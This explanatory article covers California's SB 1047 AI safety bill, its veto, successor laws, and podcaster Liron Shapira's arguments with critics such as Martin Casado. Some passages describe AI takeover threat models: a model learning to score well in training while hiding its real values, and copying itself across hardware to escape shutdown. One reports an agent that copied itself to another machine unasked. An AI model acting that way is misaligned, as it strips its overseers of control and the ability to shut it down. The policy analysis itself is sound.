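# Liron Shapira on California's SB 1047 and its veto

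## Liron Shapira and what SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed legal safety duties on companies training the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Liron Shapira, a tech entrepreneur, was one of the bill's public supporters. He hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about whether AI will destroy humanity.

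Shapira was working on startups in Silicon Valley by 2010, according to *AI News Crossover*, a 2025 joint podcast episode from The Cognitive Revolution. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, Shapira says a December 2023 interview took place six months before the show began, so Doom Debates was only a few months old when SB 1047 reached its final votes. Shapira describes the mission of *Doom Debates* as raising awareness of "imminent extinction from AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task) and building a forum for good debate. The show staged a debate on the bill in August 2024.

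P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shapira's is 50% by 2050. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, from mid-2026, Shapira defined the bad outcome as the permanent loss of more than 99% of all future value, or, more simply, a future with less value in it than the present. The 50% is a subjective probability, not a figure calculated from data, and Shapira is comfortable moving it by tens of percentage points. Shapira rejects estimates like 0.01%, and chose 50% partly to express how overconfident they look. On The Cognitive Revolution, Shapira called any figure from 10 to 90% sane. The case for binding law therefore doesn't depend on the exact figure, since someone at 10% with the same idea of the stakes would probably want much the same rules.

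Shapira expects no second attempt at getting AI right, and so wants rules in advance. Developers shape a model by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. Shapira, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects a capable enough system to learn how to score well without acquiring the values its trainers intended. Shapira thinks the difference will show only once the system has more power than its trainers, when nobody can test it again. People control other animals because people are smarter, Shapira argues, and against a smarter AI they would end up "way behind and never gonna catch up." If so, suing a company afterwards would do very little good. Shapira doesn't expect the companies to stop themselves either, because the people who run them are those who already think running an AI company is moral. Nor does Shapira see violence as a way to change policy, arguing that all of humanity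 has to come along and that democracy is the system for that.

Shapira made those remarks two years after the bill, in a discussion of an international treaty backed by force as a last resort, which is a much harsher policy than SB 1047 was.

### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) put its main duties on the developer of a "covered model". A newly trained model would have counted as covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that computing power cost more than $100 million, based on the developer's reasonable estimate using average cloud prices when training began.

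The two thresholds coincide when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing is cheaper than that, the dollar threshold determines which models the bill would have covered. A company that got its 10^26 operations for $60 million would have had no obligations under the bill for that model, however capable it was. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the operations threshold every year, but it had no power over the dollar threshold, which could change only with inflation. As computing got cheaper, the bill would have exempted larger and larger training runs unless the legislature amended it.

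Fine-tuning means adjusting a trained model's internal numbers by exposing it to more data. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. The original developer would have kept some responsibility for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and fine-tuned copies that did not meet both thresholds.

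### What a developer had to do

Nearly every duty referred to "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other comparably serious harms. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

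Shapira divides AI catastrophe into people misusing AI and AI acting against people, and considers the second more likely. The bill's weapons clause mainly addresses the first. The clause on autonomous conduct comes closest to Shapira's main worry, though its $500 million damage threshold is far below extinction.

Before training started, the developer had to have protections in place against theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to shut the model down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. It did not extend to copies on other people's machines, so a company could publish an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) without needing a way to recall it. This limit was sensible for open-weight developers, but it meant the provision would have done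 little against the scenario Shapira describes, in which a system escapes and makes new copies of itself.

The bill's central requirement was that the developer also write a safety and security protocol before training. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and when it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The tests had to account for what others might later do to the model, such as removing its safeguards. The developer had to name a senior person to make sure staff followed the protocol. It then had to publish the protocol, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and send that version to the state attorney general, who could demand the unredacted one.

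Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. The same rules would have applied to using the model inside the company for anything beyond training and evaluation.

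"Reasonable care," the ordinary standard in negligence law, means what a careful person would do in the circumstances. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that everyone already has this duty and that the bill reused the term partly to remind companies of it. The bill listed four considerations, none conclusive, for courts judging whether a developer had met the standard: the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers would have rewarded a company for being ahead of its competitors, but it might also have excused one when the whole industry was careless.

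Other duties would have continued after a model's release. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's parameters, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

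The whistleblower provisions were broader than the bill's other provisions. A developer could not prevent employees from going to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports about such a risk were protected even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill's other duties. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

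The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who were buying enough computing power to train a covered model. It would have set up a planning group for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but only if a later state budget paid for it.

### Enforcement

The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that the attorney general could hold developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill's text was somewhat narrower, since the attorney general would have had to show a violation of the act, not just that harm had occurred. A company that had taken reasonable care and met its other duties would have had a defense under the bill even after a catastrophe, though other laws would still have applied.

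A violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that created an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. The court orders matter most for someone with Shapira's premises, because the attorney general could seek one over any violation, even if nobody had been hurt.

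### Two developers

Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model large enough to be a covered model and spends $5 million on computing power to adapt it for reading medical records. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, that buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the fine-tuning threshold. Whatever the price of computing power, the startup's spending is also below the $10 million floor. It would therefore not be a "developer" and would not have to provide a protocol, shutdown capability, audit, compliance statement or incident report.

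It is less clear whether the original developer would have been responsible for the startup's version. The definition of a derivative includes copies fine-tuned with less than the threshold amount of computing power, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, that excludes a $5 million adaptation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives the definition in the same words. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have avoided the literal reading. Even under that reading, the original developer would have had to test in advance for the risks of later modification, however little the modification cost. It also could not have used the license to shift its liability to the startup, because the bill would have made such terms void.

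A laboratory that spent $150 million on computing power for a new model would get 1.5 × 10^26 operations at the same price. It would meet both conditions, so every developer duty described above would apply to it. Before training, it would need the security measures, the shutdown capability and the published protocol. Before release, it would have to test the model, keep the records and put safeguards in place. It would file its first compliance statement within 30 days of release, and the yearly audits and reviews would follow. A first violation that caused harm could bring up to $15 million in penalties and a later one up to $45 million, plus any damages. Those penalties are small compared with the $500 million of damage that the bill used as a marker of critical harm.

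### The bill's path through the legislature

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). On 15 August Wiener amended it heavily in response to industry advice. The amendments removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty of perjury for developers' false statements to the state. They also replaced the standard of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with one of reasonable care. The final text kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance.

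The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval 30 to 9 the next day. Same-day announcements from Senator Scott Wiener's office give slightly different counts, with 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. In the second announcement, Wiener called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure" that wrote into law what the largest AI companies had already promised voluntarily.

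The bill's formal sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The show notes to Doom Debates' *SB 1047 AI Regulation Debate* (2024) list the key supporters as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the AI company Anthropic, the campaign group PauseAI and about two-thirds of California voters surveyed. They list the key opponents as OpenAI, Google, Meta, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Critics complained that the bill was vaguely worded and would favor the largest companies over small ones.

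## Shapira's case for the bill and replies to its opponents, summer 2024

Shapira's fullest reply to opponents of AI regulation that summer was a podcast episode about Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z. Doom Debates' *Liron Reacts to Martin Casado's AI Claims* (2024) came out on 31 July, four weeks before the Assembly's final vote. Casado did not take part. Shapira played clips from The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, a June interview of Casado by the podcaster Nathan Labenz, and paused them to respond. He never named SB 1047 in the episode. He argued for regulating advanced AI in general, so how his arguments apply to the bill has to be inferred.

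a16z was the loudest of the bill's opponents. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which backed the bill, called the firm's campaign confrontational and dishonest, but suggested that other opponents may have had more political clout. Casado told Labenz that he had become vocal only because he found the proposed rules so dangerous.

### Casado's view of AI

Casado expected AI to keep improving steadily, as he thought it had for 80 years, without changing the nature of computers. He argued that a language model averages over what people have written and returns roughly what a typical person would say next, which works where examples are plentiful. But he considered the world "heavy-tailed", meaning most of the distinct situations a system meets are rare, even if a few common ones make up most of the volume. His example was a chatbot that answers 90% of requests to an IT help desk. If most of those are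 password resets, people may still have to handle half of the different kinds of problem. He saw the same pattern in self-driving cars, where companies had spent about $100 billion and the economics were still, he said, three times worse than Uber's.

The rest of Casado's argument draws on his past work running physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In his view, people did the hard part by dividing the world into concepts and writing them down, and models recover that structure. To act in the physical world, a machine would have to simulate it, and computers can't simulate chaotic systems for long. He gave the example of two liquids of different densities, one on top of the other. After 30 years of trying, researchers still could not predict exactly how they would mix. He therefore saw no sign of a runaway process leading to superintelligence (AI far more capable than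 people). A law written to prevent one would have drawbacks and, as far as he could see, very little benefit.

### Shapira's reply about intelligence

Shapira thought Casado had left out intelligence itself. In the transcript, which he republished in 2026 with *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, he defines intelligence as the ability to find tiny, valuable targets in an exponentially large space of possibilities. One such space is all the strings of words that could make up an essay, and Shapira put its size at 10 to the power of a million. A model that had read a trillion essays would have seen almost none of that space, yet models can write an acceptable new essay on request. Shapira called that creativity and said Casado was wrong to treat it as a faster version of what computers already did.

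The size of the space doesn't settle whether a model is creative. A straight line drawn through a few points gives values at infinitely many others, and nobody would call the line creative. Shapira's better argument is that a model can get from few examples to good answers because training builds internal concepts that match regularities in the world. Finding those regularities is the hard part, whether or not someone describes the result as averaging, so some of the quarrel is about words. The real disagreement is over how far the ability extends beyond the training data, which neither man could answer in 2024.

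Shapira had the stronger case on simulation. He pointed out that he couldn't predict the movement of the air in his house but could still walk to the kitchen and get a snack. People get things done by working with the predictable parts of the world and keeping the rest from interfering. An AI that did this better than people would be powerful without simulating anything in detail. Labenz had made much the same point to Casado, who answered that acting in the physical world does require simulating it. Since people manage without simulating it, Casado's claim can't be right in any sense that would hold AI back.

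Shapira also complained that Casado's theory explained AI's abilities only after AI had shown them. Labenz had tried to get a prediction from Casado by describing biology models that learn how genes and proteins interact, well enough to find medicines. Casado said he fully expected this and that it would be "a little bit more insight". Yet he had earlier used the cell as an example of something complex enough to study for a lifetime. Casado then said he would change his mind if AI could simulate nonlinear systems in ways that older methods can't, and Shapira gave him credit for naming such a result.

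Shapira's own forecast was about as hard to test. He thought AI was probably a few ideas away from general intelligence, and that getting there might take one year or fifty. But he was open about the uncertainty, and he offered to bet on what GPT-5 would be able to do.

Shapira's definition also doesn't fully explain his fear, since a chess program finds small targets in a huge space and threatens nobody. The danger depends on breadth, and for that Shapira relied on the trend of AI mastering larger and larger domains and on an analogy from evolution. Relatively few genetic changes separate human brains from those of other apes, and humans took over the planet. The analogy shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects, but it is only one case and can't show that language models were a similarly small step away.

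The two had already argued about this on X on 27 July, in a thread that was not about the bill. Casado wrote that more computing power could exhaustively search a game like Go. Shapira asked if he meant more computing power than could physically exist, since programs win at Go without searching everything. He then brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows simple rules but behaves unpredictably, because it seemed to belong in both of Casado's categories, "search" and "simulation". Casado replied that its rules, unlike those of physics, are fully known. He did not answer Shapira's last message.

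### How the dispute over regulation depends on it

The discussion of regulation begins two and a quarter hours into the episode. Casado described himself as a lifelong liberal who thinks regulation matters. He complained that nobody had defined AI, and that the definitions in proposed laws were broad enough to cover nearly all software. He said governments had regulated software for decades and should continue in the same way.

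Shapira offered a definition on the spot: "Systems that can map inputs to outputs better than humans in broad domains." Microsoft Word would not count, because its domain is narrow. Regulators could concentrate on unclear cases, such as a system for medical diagnosis. He also liked Labenz's proposed distinction that developers train these systems instead of engineering them and often don't know what the systems will be able to do.

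Shapira's definition would have been hard to use as law because a company can't know before training whether a model will outperform people across broad domains. SB 1047 used computing power and cost, which a company could estimate beforehand. This was a better answer to Casado than the one Shapira gave, because a threshold of $100 million in computing costs would have excluded software such as word processors, however loosely the bill defined AI.

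Shapira then said that he is normally a techno-optimist but would treat AI differently from other technology. For virtual reality, he would let companies build what they liked, then recall the bad products and punish the people responsible. With an uncontrollable superintelligence, he said, "regulating a punishment is useless", and the only thing left to regulate is its creation.

Shapira conceded that if the risk of extinction really were very low, he would agree with Casado that these regulations were crazy. He skipped the last third of the interview because it assumed a world that was not doomed, though he was sympathetic to many of the points Casado made there. He found it "a little ridiculous" to discuss policy with someone who didn't see that doom was very likely. For Shapira, the argument about regulation depended on P(doom), which depended on what intelligence is and whether machines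 could soon have more of it than people.

Shapira conceded more than he needed to here. The bill's definition of critical harm included a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage, which doesn't require superintelligence. Someone could accept everything Casado said about heavy tails and still want a company to check whether its model would help a terrorist make a pathogen. Shapira's argument also supports a much stricter law than SB 1047, which would be at most a start. The bill would have let a company build a superintelligence if it took reasonable care, while Shapira wanted to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable one.

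### The Elmore–Tanaka debate and the polls

On 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote, Shapira hosted a debate on the bill. Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, argued for it. Greg Tanaka, a Palo Alto city councilmember, argued against it. The Doom Debates show notes describe the bill as the leading attempt by a US state to regulate catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Shapira's own reasoning is in the Casado episode, not this one.

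Both guests cited evidence of how much support the bill had. Tanaka pointed to a public list of organizations that had registered a position, the vast majority of them against. Elmore cited two surveys of California voters, in which 77% and 59% were in favor. These results don't contradict each other, because the list and the surveys cover different groups. The list includes only organizations with enough at stake to file a position, and a small trade association counts as much as a large union. Most of the voters surveyed had probably never heard of the bill before the interviewer described it.

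The description therefore matters, and supporters of regulation ran both surveys. The 77% came from the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill. The 59% came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Since both groups supported regulation, the 18-point gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how they asked. Opponents also had a poll, which Astral Codex Ten mocked for describing the bill as a disaster for innovation and then asking people if they liked it.

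A later poll is better evidence because the pollsters agreed on its wording with Dean Ball, a policy analyst and one of the bill's most prominent critics. It found 62% for the bill and 25% against, or about 71% in favor among people with an opinion. This roughly supports the show notes' claim of "about a 2/3 majority", which is close to the average of Elmore's two figures. The 77% looks too high. None of the polls measured how much voters cared, or whether they would have kept their view after a month of advertisements from each side.

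### The industry's objections

The most widely heard complaint was that the bill would crush startups. Casado said lawmakers were "inhibiting innovation of startups", and an interview on a16z's website with another partner, Anjney Midha, warned of a new regulator funded by fees and fines, and of jail for developers who misrepresented a model's capabilities to it. Wiener protested on 1 July in a letter to both firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). a16z's reply of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), said the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology.

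Shapira had no specific reply about startups. He agreed that government is often incompetent and that such regulation is scary, but said the risk of extinction outweighed these concerns. Other supporters gave specific replies. At a hearing recorded by CalMatters, Wiener said the bill was "not about regulating startups" and concerned the large labs. A startup founder made the same case in the Los Angeles Times (2024), writing that the standards would apply to the underlying models that startups build their products on. The article *Lies and deception* added that the criminal penalty applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government.

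The supporters were right about direct costs. A startup spending $5 million to adapt a model would have had no developer duties, and the August amendments removed both the new regulator and the perjury penalty. Startups could still have suffered indirectly if large companies had released fewer models for them to build on. Meta and Google argued more broadly in letters to lawmakers that the bill would hurt innovation, and Google said it would make California one of the world's least favorable places for AI, according to LAist. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, rejected the idea that the state had to choose between safety and innovation in *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation* (2024). Neither side could show how much the bill would affect innovation.

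The worry about indirect costs is mostly about open-weight models. Casado compared them to the free scanning tools used in the early days of the internet to find weaknesses in computer systems. Criminals used the scanners too, but the authorities went after the criminals, and the tools became part of the defense. Labenz noted that even some safety-minded backers of SB 1047 thought the release of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, had been good for safety because it let more people study such a model.

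Shapira answered by imagining a hacker in a basement who takes the latest Llama model, already close to superintelligence, and pushes it "all the way over". If that could happen, nobody could undo the release, and Casado's comparison fails, because a society can recover from the misuse of a scanner. But this is an argument against publishing such a model at all, and it doesn't show that the bill would have left open-weight developers unharmed. They had reason for concern, because they would have had to consider what strangers might do after removing the safeguards, and for a dangerous enough model, reasonable care might have meant keeping it private. Shapira would presumably have called that the point of the law. The objection is right that the bill would have burdened these developers, but whether that was a fault depends on how dangerous the models would become.

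Shapira's reasoning is least useful on liability. Labenz asked Casado if Meta should be held responsible for an open-weight model that helped someone trick a victim into revealing personal details. Casado said no, unless Meta had trained it for that purpose, and asked if Labenz would say the same about a database. Shapira believes punishment after the fact can't deal with the worst outcome, but that is a reason to want something other than liability and doesn't justify the bill's penalties.

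Nathan Calvin, the sponsors' lawyer, gave the best defense. He told 80,000 Hours that some companies look at Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and conclude that nobody can sue them over software at all. He thought ordinary negligence law might already allow a lawsuit after an AI catastrophe. The scam that Labenz described would also have fallen far short of a critical harm under the bill. Ball raised concerns about liability in a debate with Calvin, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, and one of them remains valid despite Calvin's answer. The industry had few settled safety practices, so a company could not be sure what a court would think reasonable. This uncertainty is a real burden, though negligence law imposes it on every new industry.

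Casado was more flexible than his slogans implied. When Labenz suggested that a company selling AI agents that make phone calls should ensure the agents refuse plainly criminal requests, Casado called this "totally fair". Shapira didn't play that passage, which would have shown his listeners that Casado accepted some duties for developers even though he didn't believe in superintelligence.

Casado also used the internet's history to argue that the risk was speculative. He said early computer worms had disrupted hospitals, whereas people now wanted laws against "theoretical threats on bioweapons that don't even exist yet". Shapira replied that no large group of serious experts had ever warned that the internet would cause human extinction within a couple of decades. He cited Geoffrey Hinton. By Shapira's account, Hinton's own estimate of the risk was above 50%, but he lowered it to between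 10 and 20% out of respect for colleagues who thought the risk was smaller. *Lies and deception* reported that over a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported the bill.

Expert worry on this scale is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it falls well short of establishing Shapira's 50% estimate, and Hinton's revision shows how uncertain such estimates are. Casado's standard has a worse problem, because lawmakers who must wait for a demonstrated disaster can never act in time to prevent an irreversible one. Wiener's answer didn't depend on any estimate. He told the hearing that developers should do basic safety evaluations "to identify is there a risk". Disagreement about what the tests would find is a good reason to require them.

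Casado wanted to regulate uses instead. He said that after the worms, governments regulated the applications and the industries and left "the math and the computer science" alone. He added that there was no correlation between danger and computing power. Shapira's point about punishment is a strong reply to this proposal, though he made it in answer to a different passage. The founder in the Los Angeles Times made the same point without relying on superintelligence, arguing that cyberattacks and the use of bioweapons are already illegal and that the law lacked a way to prevent the harm. Use-based regulation works well when the user is a hospital or a bank that can lose its license, but it does little about a terrorist and nothing about a system acting on its own.

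Casado's argument about computing power was stronger, though he overstated it. Larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, but a small model built for biology could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. SB 1047 used its thresholds to decide who had to run tests, and the tests were supposed to find the danger. The thresholds were a crude measure, but using them this way is defensible as long as the dangerous models are also the expensive ones.

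## The veto of September 2024 and Shapira's position since

In his veto letter of 29 September 2024, Newsom accepted much of the case for SB 1047. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, promised "proactive guardrails", and said the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and held large systems to strict standards for "even the most basic functions".

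Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who favored the bill, analyzed the veto letter line by line in the newsletter thezvi. He did not believe the complaint about small models. Weeks earlier Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect", but now he objected that it left out small developers. Mowshowitz thought a wider bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He attributed the veto to some mix of worry about the industry, lobbying and presidential ambition. The journalist Kelsey Piper also blamed lobbyists, and noted that exempting cheaper models keeps barriers to entry low for startups. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", though he had written nearly the opposite in his letter.

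Whatever his motives, Newsom had a point about small models. Ashwinee Panda, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, called the passage prescient because more developers were learning distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. Casado had told The Cognitive Revolution in June that distillation was very effective. A distilled model can be cheap, and as a newly trained model it would probably not have counted as a derivative under the bill. But someone has to build the large model first, and SB 1047 would have required that developer to check it for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A warning from those checks would have been useful even if the law did not cover the distilled models. A partial law would be worse than none only if it made people careless, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would.

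### Rules on uses

Newsom seems to have been more serious about use-based regulation. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to cover only AI in high-risk settings and had proposed a group of researchers, led by Fei-Fei Li, to work out new guardrails. Li, whose AI startup had raised $230 million, had vocally opposed SB 1047.

The letter's line about basic functions misdescribed the bill, which put its duties on whoever built the model. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill. Mowshowitz added that people can quickly adapt a capable general model to almost any purpose, so nobody can restrict it to approved uses after release. The model that answers the shop's emails could also answer questions about pathogens. Shapira had said something similar about punishment that summer.

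Dean Ball, the critic who had helped word the later poll, was the only person Mowshowitz found who took even some of Newsom's explanation at face value. But Ball didn't want what Newsom was proposing. One of Newsom's executive orders required companies seeking state contracts to document every use they made of generative AI, which Ball called "no way to run a civilized economy". He accepted that worse bills than SB 1047 were possible and thought its opponents would have to be "smarter, friendlier, and less cynical" to avoid them. For someone with Ball's views, the veto was therefore good news only if California chose something better than what Newsom's letter described.

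Assembly Bill 2013, which Newsom signed that year, shows how widely the alternative could reach. Starting in 2026, it required anyone offering a generative AI system to Californians to publish details of its training data, with no exemption for small developers. A startup that spent $5 million adapting someone else's model would probably have had to comply, although SB 1047 would not have covered it.

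Mowshowitz also checked stock prices for signs of the supposed harm to innovation. On 17 September traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut the bill's chances from 46% to 20%. Shares in the big AI companies made no unusual move that day or on the first trading day after the veto. He concluded that the bill couldn't have mattered much to the industry as a whole. The test makes a disaster for the industry unlikely, but it could easily miss a smaller loss. If the bill would have taken 4% off Nvidia's value, a 26-point fall in the bill's chances should have raised the shares by about 1%, and Nvidia often moves that much for no clear reason. The test also leaves out most startups, because they have no public share price.

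In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the veto a setback for oversight of large corporations. Web searches found no first-hand reaction from Shapira.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by Wiener. His office praised its "commonsense guardrails", much the language Wiener had used for SB 1047, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025). According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, developers with at least $500 million in revenue and models above a computing threshold must write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, the law relies on disclosure and does not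 forbid developers to release models that pose an unreasonable risk.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed SB 53 in SiliconANGLE (2025) for providing transparency "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates". After the veto of SB 1047, he had described that bill's core as making developers write meaningful safety policies and having some way to check that they followed them, and SB 53 kept something close to this.

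SB 53 also makes Newsom's stated reasons for the veto hard to believe. Like SB 1047, it concentrates on the largest developers, and it applies whether a hospital or a shop is using the model. MultiState thought the law unusual because it regulates the companies that develop models and not the businesses that deploy them. Newsom may have changed his mind during the year, but the simpler explanation is that he had objected to how much SB 1047 demanded. So Mowshowitz was probably right about the letter, but his forecast was less accurate. He had expected California to drift toward use-based rules like the European Union's, though he allowed that Newsom might come around.

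The revenue test addresses the complaint about startups more directly than SB 1047 did. But a developer's revenue doesn't determine how dangerous its model is, and a well-funded laboratory with no products could train an extremely powerful model without ever having to write the detailed framework. SB 1047 would have covered that laboratory because it counted spending on training.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025) said that version required large developers to publish safety plans and prohibited the release of models that posed a catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The ban on release made it more like SB 1047 than SB 53 was, though SB 1047 had set its damage threshold at $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December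 after negotiations, which CSIS's *xAI's Latest Controversy and New York's New AI Safety Bill* discusses.

Searches found no comment from Shapira on SB 53. He took part in a discussion of a federal threat to such laws on Warning Shots, a weekly show he hosts with two other AI-risk podcasters. The show notes to The AI Risk Network's *AI Regulation Is Being Bulldozed* describe a presidential executive order that "threatens to crush state-level AI regulation", though Shapira may have put it differently. MultiState had suggested that similar laws in California and New York might better withstand federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

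Shapira came closest to endorsing the RAISE Act in June 2026, when he broke his show's usual format to support Alex Bores's campaign for Congress in Manhattan. Bores, a New York assembly member, had co-written the act. In *Manhattan residents need to VOTE Alex Bores for Congress next week*, Shapira called him "by far the person who's talking sense about AI regulation" and asked listeners to vote, donate and tell their friends. When his guest, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, praised Bores for co-sponsoring one of the country's most comprehensive AI safety laws, Shapira answered "Exactly" and went on to the candidate's other merits, and neither discussed what the law required.

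They were more interested in the money spent against Bores. Adelstein said AI companies had spent $10 million to oppose him, and that a win would show other politicians they could support AI safety without losing their careers. Shapira agreed. He named a16z and OpenAI among the spenders and recommended a vote for Bores as a way to "stick it to" Marc Andreessen of a16z and two of OpenAI's leaders. He didn't mention SB 1047, although both companies had opposed it.

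Adelstein also preferred Bores's specific proposals because he thought they were more likely to work than the pause that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. Shapira neither objected nor agreed. He had just said that "Bernie's on it", and a livestream by Shapira (2026) on 1 May had included a segment titled "Bernie Sanders Gets It". Someone can back Bores or SB 1047 and still want a far stricter law.

### The case for slowing down

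In a March 2026 interview, *I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job*, Shapira explained why he wanted a stricter policy even though he loved the technology. The interviewer, Robert Wright, who publishes the Nonzero Newsletter, introduced him as a PauseAI affiliate who had joined its demonstrations and would like a pause on large training runs. Wright made most of the remarks about regulation, including the argument that it would be good if copyright claims or environmental rules for data centers slowed AI companies down.

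Shapira had spent the previous weeks running four coding agents at once. He compared it to having a million dollars a year to spend on engineers, and found it "almost hypocritical" to then say that AI development had to stop. People who had wanted a halt in 2023 now had to explain what the world would have gained by going without such tools, given that AI still seemed safe. Shapira answered that the gamble had been imprudent even though "so far we won". He compared people to Icarus, who keeps flying higher because he enjoys it. He thought AI was "very net positive right now" and refused to argue from present harms to future doom, because he expected the future to be different in kind.

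He is right that the years without disaster since SB 1047 are very weak evidence against him. If his 50% risk by 2050 is spread evenly over the 26 years after the bill, each year carries a risk of about 2.6%, and two years without disaster would be about 95% likely. The evidence is weaker still if most of the danger comes later, as he expects.

The Icarus comparison applies equally well to computers at any level of capability. Someone could have used it against every earlier computer, and no run of successes could refute it. It can guide policy only with some sign that the limit is near. Shapira offered one when he separated the question of whether AI can kill everyone from whether it will. In March 2026 he thought it still couldn't, because people could switch off even a system that was doing its best to go rogue. He expected that to change once AI could hide copies of itself across the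 world's hardware.

Wright gave an example of what such a sign might look like. By his account, the creator of OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a person's computer, told it he hoped nobody would steal his laptop. It then copied some version of itself to his home machine without being asked. The copy did not include the model, which was still running on the model developer's servers, so the developer could have cut it off. SB 1047's shutdown rule would have been enough here, but not if the model had also copied its own parameters.

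A legislature could require a test for that ability, and SB 1047 partly did so by making developers assess whether a model might cause critical harm with little human oversight. But Shapira wants developers to stop before a model can escape, and he didn't say how much warning the tests would give. He also didn't expect the companies to be cautious on their own. He noted that Elon Musk publicly put P(doom) at 20% and was building the technology anyway. He also cited David Duvenaud, a former Anthropic researcher who, by Shapira's account, put his own at 80% and doubted that the company should continue its research.

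### The Casado episode, two years on

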